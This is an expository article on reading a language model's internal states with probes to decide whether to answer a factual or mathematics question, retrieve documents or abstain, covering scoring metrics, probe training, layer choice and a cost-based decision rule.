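# Using a language model's internal states to decide when to answer, abstain or retrieve

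## The decision to answer, retrieve or abstain, and when a model can be read

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It can answer a factual question from what it stored in its parameters during training, but the answer is usually fluent whether or not the fact is there. The system around the model can instead fetch documents and give them to the model before it answers, or decline to answer. To choose, it has to estimate how likely the model is to be right without documents. Some systems base that estimate on the numbers the model computes internally on the way to its answer.

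The ability to make such an estimate is called self-knowledge, which *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) defines as a model's ability to recognise its own knowledge. In this functional sense, a model has self-knowledge to the extent that a score drawn from it separates the questions it can answer from the ones it can't. This doesn't imply that the model has experiences.

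### From the question to the answer

*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example question "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" The model first processes the whole prompt in a single pass, called prefill. Each token in the prompt has a vector of numbers, its hidden state, which every layer of the network updates using information from earlier tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model common in this research, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. A ten-token prompt therefore produces 320 hidden states, one per token at each layer, before the model generates any of the answer.

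The vectors at the last token of the prompt are the natural place to look for confidence, since only they can reflect the entire question. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Knowing When to Quit* that a hidden state depends only on the prompt and the text up to its own position. In a question that asks who wrote a particular novel, the hidden state at "wrote" cannot reflect the title, which comes later.

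The model uses the final layer's vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which might be 0.8 for "Jane". The system picks a token, appends it to the text, runs the network again for the new token, and repeats until the answer is complete. Each token of the answer has its own hidden states. The answer may be "Jane Austen". Fu and colleagues give another possible response, which describes the book as a nineteenth-century novel and then attributes it to Charlotte Brontë. A reader who did not know the novel would have little reason to prefer one response to the other.

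A probe turns a hidden state into a confidence score. It is a small classifier or regressor, separate from the model, that predicts whether the model's answer will be correct. To build one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, save a hidden state for each question, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit the probe to those labels. The linear probe that Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, uses fits on one line:

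p(correct | h) = σ(w · h + b)

The probe computes σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w holds one learned weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and the logistic function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A trained probe might return 0.93 for the question about Austen and 0.31 for one about the novel's first Danish translator. Kale used 1,800 questions per subject area and kept 40% of them for testing.

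### Why not search every time

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system sends the question to a search engine or document index and adds the best passages to the prompt, such as an encyclopedia entry on the novel in question. A model's closed-book accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly without this help. Adaptive retrieval fetches documents only for the questions, or the points in an answer, that seem to need them. A trigger is the rule that starts the search, such as "search if the probe's output is below 0.5". A trigger can also start an abstention, in which the model writes "I don't know" or the system withholds the model's answer.

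Searching for every question would make the trigger unnecessary, and it often improves accuracy. Moskvoretskii and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a Wikipedia index and 500 questions from each of six datasets. Constant retrieval raised accuracy from 17.6% to 31.2% on SQuAD, a set of questions about encyclopedia passages, and from 28.6% to 41.0% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. It lowered accuracy on TriviaQA's trivia questions. Each search also adds a delay and gives the model a longer prompt to process. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems that search in many steps, cites both this overhead and the risk that poor documents mislead the model as reasons to retrieve selectively.

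That second risk can be large. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026), a study of questions about public companies, measures a "distraction rate", which is how often a model that answers correctly without documents gets the answer wrong once irrelevant text is added to the prompt. For founding years, the rate for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model was between 38% and 45%, depending on the model's initial accuracy. For GPT-5 it was about 50%, with a wide margin of error. A decent search engine should do less damage, because these tests supply irrelevant text on purpose and models are easily misled about founding years. But the tests do show that a needless search can make a model get wrong a question it would have answered correctly without one.

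Retrieval is also not a safe default for questions that have no answer. According to *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), search generally improved accuracy on answerable questions but made models less likely to abstain on unanswerable ones. Complex reasoning models and deep research systems were more prone to needless searching. If a user asks what year Jane Austen won the Nobel Prize, search results about Austen and the prize give the model material for a wrong answer.

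A trigger can therefore make two kinds of error. It can judge that the model can answer when its answer is wrong, which Fu and colleagues call an illusion, or that the model can't answer when its answer would have been right, which they call an omission. Illusions expose users to false statements, while omissions cause needless searches or refusals.

### How to score a confidence signal

Researchers mostly judge a confidence score by whether it ranks right answers above wrong ones and whether answers scored at, say, 80% are right about 80% of the time.

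AUROC measures ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model answers two questions correctly, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrectly, with scores of 0.7 and 0.2. Three of the four pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer are in the right order (only 0.6 against 0.7 fails), so the AUROC is 0.75.

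Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between stated confidence and the observed rate of correct answers. To compute it, one sorts the questions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps across bins, weighting each bin by its number of questions. If a probe assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 50 questions and the model gets 35 right, the gap in that bin is 0.2. If it assigns 0.5 to another 50 and the model gets 25 right, the gap is zero. The ECE over all 100 questions is 0.1.

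A score can be well calibrated but bad at ranking right answers above wrong ones, or the reverse. Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, give examples from human memory tests. Someone who expects to get 75% of the items right, and does, is perfectly calibrated but may not know which items those are. Someone who reports 100% confidence on every correct item and 60% on every wrong one ranks them perfectly but is poorly calibrated. Similarly, if a model had 75% closed-book accuracy, a probe that returned 0.75 for every question would have a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, and it would be useless as a trigger because it would score every question the same.

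Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. It matters because a system can look accurate by answering very few questions. For example, suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right closed-book, but the system gives only the 50 answers with the highest confidence. If 42 of those are correct, coverage is 50% and selective accuracy, the accuracy on answered questions, is 84%. The system has also withheld 18 answers that would have been correct.

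### Four moments for a reading

A system can measure the model's confidence at four points between receiving a question and answering it. Later measurements draw on more information, but the system has used more computation by then.

A system can read the model's internal states right after the question, when prefill has finished and no output token exists. This pre-generation signal draws only on the question and what the layers have computed from it. It requires one pass over the prompt, which a direct answer would have needed anyway, but there is no answer to judge yet. Davidov and colleagues, who work mainly on long mathematical solutions, argue that the prompt alone often reveals little about which line of reasoning the model will take or where it will fail, and that random sampling of tokens makes this worse. Their argument is weaker for short factual questions, since an answer like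 "Jane Austen" can vary in fewer ways than a page of algebra.

A draft-based signal comes from a trial answer, or the first part of one, that the system may discard. If the draft names Charlotte Brontë, the system can examine the probabilities and hidden states from generating that name. If it generates five drafts, it can also count how many agree. Every draft uses tokens and makes the user wait longer for a response, but this overhead can be small. In the comparison by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, one simple method averaged the uncertainty over an answer's tokens and searched when the average was high. On TriviaQA it used 1.3 model calls and 0.30 searches per question, which is consistent with one draft for every question and a second answer for the 30% that went to search.

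When a system reads the model's internal states during the real answer, the network's computation is similar, but the text is now meant for the user. At each token, the system has the question and the text so far, and has spent compute only on those. It can stop, or retrieve documents for the sentence in progress. Davidov and colleagues attach a small probe that estimates, at every token, the probability that the finished solution will be correct, given the prompt and the text so far.

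More text seems to make a model's judgement firmer. Fu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, write solutions to mathematics problems, then asked it at successive points along each solution whether it could solve the problem correctly. As the solution grew, the scores moved toward 1 when the model's final verdict was "yes" and toward 0 when it was "no". The scores were compared with the model's own final verdict, not with the correctness of the solution, so they are evidence that the model grew more certain but leave open whether that certainty was justified.

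Finally, a post-generation signal comes from the complete answer, after the model has spent all the time and computation needed to produce it. The system can still withhold the answer, or it can search and answer again, which takes more of both. In an application that displays words as the model writes them, the user may already have read about Charlotte Brontë before the system flags the answer.

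### What a system reads, and when it reads it

"Internal-state" describes what a system reads, while "pre-generation" means that it reads before the model generates an answer. Papers often conflate the two, so readers assume that a method runs early or takes little compute because it reads the model's internal states.

Papers disagree about which retrieval systems use a model's internal states. Moskvoretskii and colleagues include FLARE, DRAGIN and SeaKR in this group. Yet they describe FLARE as searching when a token's probability falls below a threshold, so it reacts to text the model is already generating, and they say DRAGIN monitors token probabilities too. Shi and colleagues classify DRAGIN as "probabilistic" and reserve "internal states" for SeaKR and similar systems. SeaKR does monitor internal states, but it averaged 14.6 model calls per question on datasets where each question needs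 only one fact, far more than a quick check before answering would require.

A confidence score can be based on hidden states, token probabilities or stated confidence. Hidden states carry the most information, with thousands of numbers per token per layer, but using them requires access to the model's internals and usually a trained probe. Token probabilities are computed from the last layer's hidden state and need no training to read, but they mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. Even when all the likely answers name the same author, the probability of the first token may be split among "Jane", "Austen" and "The". Stated confidence is a number the model writes when the system asks how likely it is to be right.

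| What the system reads | Before the answer | Once some or all of the answer exists |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | Kale's probe on the question | Kale's probe on the finished answer |
| Token probabilities | Fu and colleagues' yes/no score | FLARE's watch for improbable tokens |
| Stated confidence | "How likely are you to get this right?" | "How likely is your answer to be right?" |

Fu and colleagues' score can be computed before the model answers, without reading its hidden states directly. They put the question in a prompt that asks whether the model can answer it correctly, then compute P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)) from the probabilities of the two replies.

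Outsiders can often see only the text that a closed commercial model produces. Kale could collect only stated confidence from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared stated confidence with probes on five open models. When confidence was measured before the answer, the best probe on factual questions had a calibration error 0.18 lower than stated confidence and an AUROC 0.11 higher. In mathematics the advantages shrank to 0.01 and 0.05. Some of the factual gap probably arose because the probe was trained on about a thousand labelled questions in the same subject area, while the models stated their confidence without any such training. This explains the gain in AUROC less well than the gain in calibration, because rescaling the stated numbers could improve their calibration but would not change their ranking, which is what AUROC measures.

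The point at which a model is read "before the answer" also varies. Kale's early hidden states come from the end of a prompt that already asks the model to predict its own success, so a probe on the bare question would read a different vector.

### Terms from psychology

Psychologists have studied the human version of this judgement since the 1960s. They call it the "feeling of knowing", a person's sense of whether they know something they have not yet recalled. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) credit the first empirical study to J. T. Hart in 1965. In Hart's procedure, people try to answer general questions from memory, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For the questions they fail, they judge whether they would recognise the answer, and then take a multiple-choice test. *The Relationship between Feelings-of-Knowing and Partial Knowledge for General Knowledge Questions*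 (Norman, Blakstad and colleagues, 2016) used a version of this procedure with Norwegian students and scored their judgements by area under the curve, the same measure AI researchers use. The average was 0.55, slightly better than the 0.5 expected by chance. It was 0.59 on questions where the student could report some correct related fact and 0.51, in effect chance, where they could not.

AI researchers have borrowed the term "feeling of knowing" for a model's confidence before it answers, but the two are only loosely similar. Psychologists typically, though not always, ask for the judgement after a person has failed to recall the answer (Yeung, 2022, *Stability and consistency of metamemory judgments within a session*), whereas a pre-generation signal comes before the model has tried to write one. Theories also differ over where the human feeling comes from. Hart proposed that people have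 direct access to the memory, while Koriat proposed that they infer the feeling from whatever clues come to mind.

A second term borrowed from psychology is more likely to mislead. Kale uses "judgement of learning" for the confidence a model gives after answering. In psychology, a judgement of learning is a person's prediction of how likely they are to remember material they are studying, such as a name they have just seen paired with a face. Psychologists call confidence in an answer already given a "retrospective confidence judgement".

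The two behave differently in people. Yeung asked 38 adults for all three judgements while they memorised and then recognised pairs of faces and scenes, and correlated each judgement with success on a scale from −1 to 1. Over three rounds, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.60 for retrospective confidence, from 0.28 to 0.38 for feeling of knowing, and from −0.11 to 0.31 for judgements of learning. The human findings relevant to Kale's comparison are therefore those on judgements made before and after a task. *Metacognition about the past and future* (Fleming, Massoni and colleagues, 2016) calls these prospective and retrospective. *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments* (Otomo and Kawachi, 2026) reports that earlier studies typically found prospective judgements less accurate. Its own experiments vary the information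 people have when they judge, to examine whether that limit is inherent.

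## Reading confidence before the first token

Researchers can train a language model to predict, before it answers a question, whether it will be right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, added an extra output to models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained it to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. The training target for each question was the share of the model's sampled answers that were correct. A model that answers a question correctly in seven of ten attempts should therefore give it a P(IK) of 0.7.

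When trained on trivia, the score helped identify which arithmetic, coding and story-completion tasks a model could do, but it was poorly calibrated on these tasks. It also rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question, even though Kadavath and colleagues had trained it on questions without documents. A retrieval system could in principle check the score again after a search to see whether the documents helped.

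In 2024, Ji, Chen and colleagues used a model's internal states to predict whether a query was likely to produce a made-up answer (*LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*). KEEN, a method Gottesman and Geva published the same year, estimates a model's knowledge of an entity, such as a historical figure, without generating any text. Newer methods usually train a small probe and leave the model's parameters unchanged.

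### From questions to a working probe

Training a probe requires both questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) looked for datasets on which their models had middling accuracy. They avoided multiple-choice questions because a lucky guess would make a question the model can't answer look like one it can.

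The researchers then run the model on every question and grade the answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, so the model always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding). Each question then has one answer and one label, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Any grading error puts a wrong label in the probe's training data. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, report that a human check of 200 automatic grades found five mistakes, all of them correct mathematics answers marked wrong because of their formatting.

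During the same run, the software saves the hidden state at the last prompt token for each layer the researchers want to try. Training then adjusts the weights w and the constant b in the probe's formula, p = σ(w · h + b), so that p is high for questions labelled 1 and low for questions labelled 0. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights and perhaps only a thousand questions to learn from, so it can fit chance patterns in its training set. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, reduce this risk by penalising large weights. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compresses each hidden state to 16 numbers before training the probe.

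Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use an even simpler probe. They average the hidden states of all the questions the model answered correctly, average those of the questions it got wrong, and take the difference between the two averages as w. A new question's score is its position along that line, measured from the midpoint m:

score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, 1) for incorrect ones. Then w is (2, 0) and m is (2, 1). A new question at (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, slightly on the correct side. Its second number, though unusual, doesn't affect the score because both groups have the same average there. The score can rank questions, which is all that AUROC measures, but it isn't a probability. This probe was usable when trained on only 160 questions, and with 2,560 it performed as well as with the full set of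 48,540.

Nobody knows in advance which layer will work best, so researchers fit a probe at each layer and compare the results on questions kept out of training. These questions must also differ from those in the final test. Reporting the best test result from 29 layers would overstate the probe's quality, because the best of 29 noisy scores is partly due to luck. Lugoloobi and colleagues hold out a fifth of the training questions to choose the layer, token position and penalty size, then run the chosen probe once on the test set.

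Researchers can also use held-out questions to convert a probe's raw score into a probability and to set a threshold. Lugoloobi and colleagues use Platt scaling, which fits a second logistic function to map the probe's output to observed success rates. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) look for the lowest threshold above which at least 90% of the probe's predictions were right on held-out data. If no threshold meets that standard, the probe makes no predictions and the model responds as usual.

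### Why the last prompt token

Only the hidden states at the end of the prompt can reflect the whole question. To measure how much this matters, Ashok and May trained probes on every token of the questions in one multiple-choice dataset to predict which option the model would choose. Accuracy was close to chance for probes on the first quarter of the question, rose gradually after that, and jumped at the final tokens.

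As Kazei points out, the model also multiplies the final layer's vector at the last position by a single matrix to get the scores for each possible first word. The vector must therefore differ depending on whether the model is about to open with "Jane" or "I don't know".

The hidden state has to be saved before the model starts writing its answer. If the software saved it after the model had written "Charlotte", the probe could use the answer itself, and its results would not measure confidence before generation. Ghosh and colleagues found this bug in an early version of their code, which kept recording after the model had begun to write. They fixed it and added an automatic check.

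In a chat model, the last prompt token is usually part of a template that software wraps around the question. The template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Lugoloobi and colleagues consider every token in this closing part of the template as a place to read the model's internal state. They choose among these positions using held-out data, because the position affects their results.

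### What the probe learns to predict

Two probes can use the same hidden state and the same formula and still measure different things, because their training labels differ.

| Training target | Label for one question | What a low score predicts |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | Right or wrong | The model's default answer will be wrong |
| Share of correct samples | For example, 3 right out of 10 | Most randomly sampled answers will be wrong |
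| Majority vote | Whether the commonest of several answers is right | Voting won't rescue the answer |
| Agreement among samples | Whether the answers vary more than usual | The model will contradict itself |
| Entity knowledge | How much the model knows about a person or thing | The model knows little about the subject |
| Answerability | Whether the question has an answer at all | The question has a false premise or lacks information |

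Labelling each question by whether the model's greedy answer is correct best matches a system that will give the user one greedy answer. Labelling by the share of sampled answers that are correct separates questions the model sometimes gets right from those it almost never does, but takes far more computation. Lugoloobi and colleagues generated 50 answers per problem for their smaller models, but computational limits kept them to five for a larger one.

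Training a probe to predict agreement among a model's sampled answers doesn't require knowing the right answer. Ghosh and colleagues use this target, as do semantic entropy probes. But if a model wrongly answers "Charlotte Brontë" ten times out of ten, its answers agree perfectly, so a probe trained on agreement can score the wrong answer as safe to give.

Entity knowledge and answerability are less directly relevant to a trigger's decision. An entity score for Jane Austen is the same whether the question is about her most famous novel or her first Danish translator. An answerability probe might flag a question about her Nobel Prize, which she never won, but it should pass the translator question, which has an answer that the model may be unable to give.

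### Training on trivia and testing elsewhere

A probe is of limited use if it works only on questions like those in its training set. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested whether probes work on other kinds of questions, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Ministral 8B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. They trained each model's probe on TriviaQA, using 10,000 questions to choose the layer and others to fit and test the probe, and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. For comparison, they asked each model to state its chance of answering correctly, from 0 to 100%.

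| Test questions | AUROC of the trivia-trained probe | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (new questions) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

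The ranges run from the worst of the six models to the best. On the four factual datasets, the probe beat stated confidence for every model. On simple arithmetic, it did so for every model except the 70-billion-parameter Llama, whose stated confidence scored 0.91 against the probe's 0.84. A classifier given only the question's text beat the probe on TriviaQA itself, but usually transferred less well to other datasets.

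The probe does better partly because the models' stated confidence varies so little. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher, so the numbers could not rank the questions well. The replies also depended heavily on the format of the request. The numbers correlated at only 0.13 with the same models' choices from five verbal labels, such as "certain" and "mostly guessing". When wrong answers lost points and passes did not, the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had claimed at least 90% confidence.

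The transfer results are good evidence that the probe trained on TriviaQA detects something broader than quirks of that dataset, but they don't establish that each model has a single direction for "I can answer this". If a model had one, probes trained on Olympic medals and on cities should have similar weights. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared the directions from their smaller datasets and found that most were close to perpendicular. They suggest that some of these probes learned cues specific to their dataset, and that this is less likely for a probe trained on TriviaQA because its questions are more varied.

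A threshold can also fail to transfer even when the ranking does. For Ministral 8B, the trivia-trained probe ranked the city questions well, with an AUROC of 0.84, but with a threshold chosen on TriviaQA it classified only 50% of them correctly. A probe and threshold from the city questions got 77% right. The scores for a whole dataset probably shift up or down together, so a cut-off that separates good and bad trivia answers can leave almost every city question on the same side. Anyone who deploys such a probe on a new subject needs some labelled questions from that subject, if only to reset the threshold.

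### Mathematics, and routing between models

The trivia-trained probe was close to useless on GSM8K, where a typical problem takes several steps of arithmetic. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual and arithmetic correctness may correspond to different directions in the hidden state. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same probe worked well on sums such as 5 plus 2. The need for several steps may matter more than the arithmetic itself, which would fit Davidov and colleagues' argument about long solutions.

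A probe trained on mathematics can still partly predict, before the model starts answering, whether the answer will be correct. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on school and competition problems. For greedy answers, the AUROC averaged over three test sets, including GSM8K, was 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.79 for the 7-billion-parameter version. On programming problems, it was about 0.9 for two small coding models. They didn't test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code.

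More reasoning made the probe's forecast worse. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has low, medium and high settings for how long it reasons before it answers. Between the low and high settings, its accuracy on the mathematics tests rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The exact size of that drop is doubtful because one of the three test sets in the average has only 30 problems. The model solved 28 of them at the high setting, so a third of the average AUROC there depends on how the probe ranked two failures.

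A larger test gave a similar result. On nearly 3,000 problems from a competition for school students, the rank correlation between the probe's prediction and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40. This might be because more can happen after the reading when a solution is longer, and because a model that solves almost everything gives the probe few failures to learn from. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried a small neural network in place of the linear probe, in case the internal states still held the information in a more complicated form. It raised the AUROC at the high setting to 0.76 but did far worse than the linear probe on the competition problems, with a correlation of 0.11.

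The competition problems also had difficulty scores derived from students' results. Probes predicted these scores with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, much better than they predicted the model's own success. A hidden state therefore contains a good estimate of how hard people find a problem, and a carelessly trained probe could measure that instead of the model's confidence. The two differ, since the probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures better than the students' scores did at every reasoning setting.

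Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to decide which model should attempt each problem. Their router picks the model i with the highest value of

pᵢ − λcᵢ

where pᵢ is the probe's estimate that the model will succeed, cᵢ is the model's typical cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ is 0.5, a small model costs 0.1 and a large one costs 1. On an easy problem, with success estimates of 0.85 and 0.95, the small model wins by 0.80 to 0.45. On a hard one, with estimates of 0.20 and 0.90, the large model wins by 0.40 to 0.15. A search engine could take the place of the large model in the same calculation.

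The pool had five options: two 7-billion-parameter models and GPT-OSS-20B at each reasoning setting. On the MATH dataset, the router matched the 92% accuracy of the strongest option at about 70% lower cost. On the 30 competition problems, it matched the strongest option for $1.15 instead of $1.75. On GSM8K, it chose a small model that was as accurate as the most expensive option, but a developer could have found that model without a router. These figures are good points picked from a sweep over λ, whereas a deployed system has to fix λ beforehand. Each probe also needs its own model's hidden states, so the router must run the prompt through every candidate before it chooses.

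### A confidence score without training data

Labelled questions are expensive to collect for each model and subject. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) avoids them with a method called Internal Confidence, which builds on a yes/no score like that of Fu and colleagues.

The plain version takes the probability of "Yes", relative to "No", from the final layer at the last token. Chen and colleagues apply the model's output matrix, which normally turns the final layer's vector into word scores, to hidden states at earlier layers and tokens as well. Each hidden state then gives its own probability of "Yes". Internal Confidence is the weighted sum

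IC = Σₙ Σₗ wₙₗ · P(Yes | hₙₗ)

where n runs over the tokens of the prompt, l runs over the layers, and the weights add up to 1. The weights shrink with distance from the last token and the last layer, in proportion to exp(−αd²) in each direction. With α = 1, the value Chen and colleagues use throughout, distances of 0, 1 and 2 have relative weights of 1, 0.37 and 0.02. The score therefore draws almost entirely on the last few layers and tokens. On one validation set, the most informative hidden state was elsewhere, but finding it took the labelled data that the method is meant to avoid.

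Internal Confidence had an average AUROC of 0.67 for Qwen2.5-14B across two factual datasets and GSM8K, compared with 0.61 for the plain yes/no score. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 0.64 and 0.56, and for the smaller Phi-3-mini, both methods scored 0.60. The averaging in Internal Confidence didn't reliably improve calibration, although the authors claim it did. For Phi-3-mini, it raised the calibration error from 0.075 to 0.127.

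With Qwen2.5-14B on GSM8K, the method took 0.3 seconds per question, while eight methods that need a written answer took between 10 and 181 seconds. In Chen and colleagues' results, the probability of the whole answer had a higher AUROC (0.685, compared with 0.668 for the faster method) but took 25 seconds. They nevertheless describe the faster method's AUROC as the best in this comparison.

The studies share some datasets, so Internal Confidence can be roughly compared with trained probes. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, Internal Confidence scored 0.69 and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe scored 0.80, though the two teams used different prompts and grading rules. On GSM8K, Internal Confidence scored higher, at 0.66 compared with 0.53 for the trivia-trained probe. A developer with labelled questions from the right subject should probably train a probe. Without them, Internal Confidence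 may be a safer choice than a probe trained on another subject.

### Which layers carry the signal

In the six models Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, early layers predicted correctness poorly, and predictions improved until around the middle of the network, then levelled off. The best layer was 14 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and 76 of 80 for Llama 3.3 70B. Ashok and May also found early layers weak, and whether middle or late layers worked better depended on the task.

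Ghosh and colleagues tested the more specific prediction that the signal appears at an earlier layer for recall questions than for multi-step problems. They pre-registered the test, fixing their hypotheses and criteria before they saw the results. They used five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, and 500 questions from each of six datasets, three of factual questions and three of mathematics problems. Their probes predicted whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree more than usual, so the results are about the models' consistency and only indirectly about their correctness.

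In their pre-registered test, Ghosh and colleagues probed the models at five depths and recorded the first at which the AUROC reached 0.65. This depth was 14 percentage points further into the network for mathematics than for recall, which met their criterion. But the probes first passed 0.65 at only three different depths, and a stricter statistical test gave a p-value of 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They then repeated the analysis at 21 depths and required two consecutive readings above 0.65. The signal appeared at an average depth of 7% for recall and 28% for mathematics, with a p-value of 0.004.

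The second result is clearer, but it is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests because the team designed the analysis after seeing the first result. Removing GSM8K also shrinks the gap from 21 points to 13, and on the hardest mathematics problems the signal appeared almost as early as it did for recall. For 9 of the 11 combinations of model and factual dataset, a classifier that saw only the question's wording did at least as well as the probe did at the depth where the signal first appeared.

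For a trigger, the layer where a probe works best matters more than the layer where it first beats chance. On questions about popular subjects, the 7-billion-parameter chat model's probe had an AUROC of 0.80 at 5% depth and peaked at 0.88 at a deeper layer. Reading the early layer instead would save no computation if the model goes on to answer, because prefill runs through every layer anyway.

### Probe scores and "I don't know"

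Some models in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' study replied "I don't know" to some questions, even though the prompt called for an answer in a fixed format. These questions had the lowest probe scores, below those of questions the models attempted and got wrong. When Mistral 7B declined to give a birth year for Victoria, a member of the German royal family, her question scored near the bottom. The questions about Darwin and Einstein, which the model answered correctly, scored near the top, but so did the one about A. A. Milne, whose birth year it missed by ten years.

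The paper concludes that the probe measures something like confidence, and that models decline to answer only when it is very low. The evidence is suggestive, but the training labels counted "I don't know" as incorrect, so the probe may have scored the questions that models declined low partly because it had learned to recognise an upcoming refusal.

Refusals are easier to predict than errors in some settings. Ashok and May trained probes to predict whether a model would decline a question after writing out its reasoning. On two datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, the probes made confident predictions for 15% and 44% of questions and were right over 90% of the time. The same approach failed to predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Ashok and May attribute this failure to the fact that predicting errors requires knowledge the model lacks. However, Moreno Cencerrado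 and colleagues' probes did predict wrong answers to open questions, which suggests that the problem may be specific to multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses may make the labels less reliable.

Kazei separated refusals from errors in three small models, using 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, declined 147 and got 402 wrong. A probe of the hidden state before the first word could distinguish the questions the model would decline from those it would get wrong with an AUROC of 0.94, well above what the questions' wording alone allowed. It was much harder to predict whether an answer would be correct, and the hidden state added little to the wording for that task.

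The correctness signal varied widely between models. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, using the hidden state improved the accuracy of predicting correctness over the question's wording alone by 25 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B, but by only 4 for Qwen3-1.7B. Size doesn't explain the difference, because a larger Qwen model gained only 6 points. Kazei notes that Meta's training for Llama 3 included a stage that taught it to decline questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, while the reports on the other models describe nothing similar. That stage is a plausible cause, but nobody has tested it by training the same model with and without it.

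Kazei also pushed Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state at the last prompt token along the direction that separates refusals from errors. At the strongest push towards refusal, all 30 sampled questions that the model had answered wrongly got replies that opened like refusals, typically with "As of". Only 30% of the replies ended as refusals, and most of the rest gave an answer. Pushing the other way turned 77% of sampled refusals into wrong answers, but 93% of sampled correct answers stayed correct. The direction seems to control how the reply begins but has little effect on whether the model has the fact. A trigger built on it would mostly flag questions that the model was about to decline anyway and miss its confident errors.

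## From a confidence score to an action

When a probe score is 0.6, whether the system should give the user the model's answer also depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, how much time and money a search would take, and how much the search would help.

### The decision rule

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining is worth 0. A search costs c points, which stand for the delay and the extra computation. The model has a chance p of answering correctly unaided and a chance q after a search. The average value of each action is then:

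- answer directly: p − L(1 − p) = p(1 + L) − L
- search, then answer: q(1 + L) − L − c
- abstain: 0

The system should take the action with the highest value. Answering beats abstaining when

p > L/(1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains (L = 1), the model needs a better than even chance of being right to justify answering. If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one gains 1, it needs a chance above 90%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) cites a 1970 paper by Chow for this rule.

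Searching beats answering directly when q(1 + L) − c is greater than p(1 + L), or

p < q − c/(1 + L)

The points deducted for a search are divided by 1 + L because turning a wrong answer into a right one gains 1 + L points. The deduction therefore matters less when errors are more harmful. Searching must also have a higher expected score than abstaining, which requires q > (L + c)/(1 + L).

If L = 1, c = 0.1 and q = 0.75, a search is worth 2 × 0.75 − 1 − 0.1 = 0.4 points. A direct answer is worth 2p − 1, which exceeds 0.4 only when p is above 0.70, so the system should answer above 0.70 and search below it. It should never abstain, because a search is always worth more than the 0 points for abstaining. At p = 0.72 it should answer directly even though a search would make the answer slightly more likely to be correct, because the improvement adds only 0.06 points and the search deducts 0.1.

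If q falls to 0.5, a search is worth 2 × 0.5 − 1 − 0.1 = −0.1 points, which is worse than abstaining. The system should then answer when p is above 0.5 and abstain otherwise.

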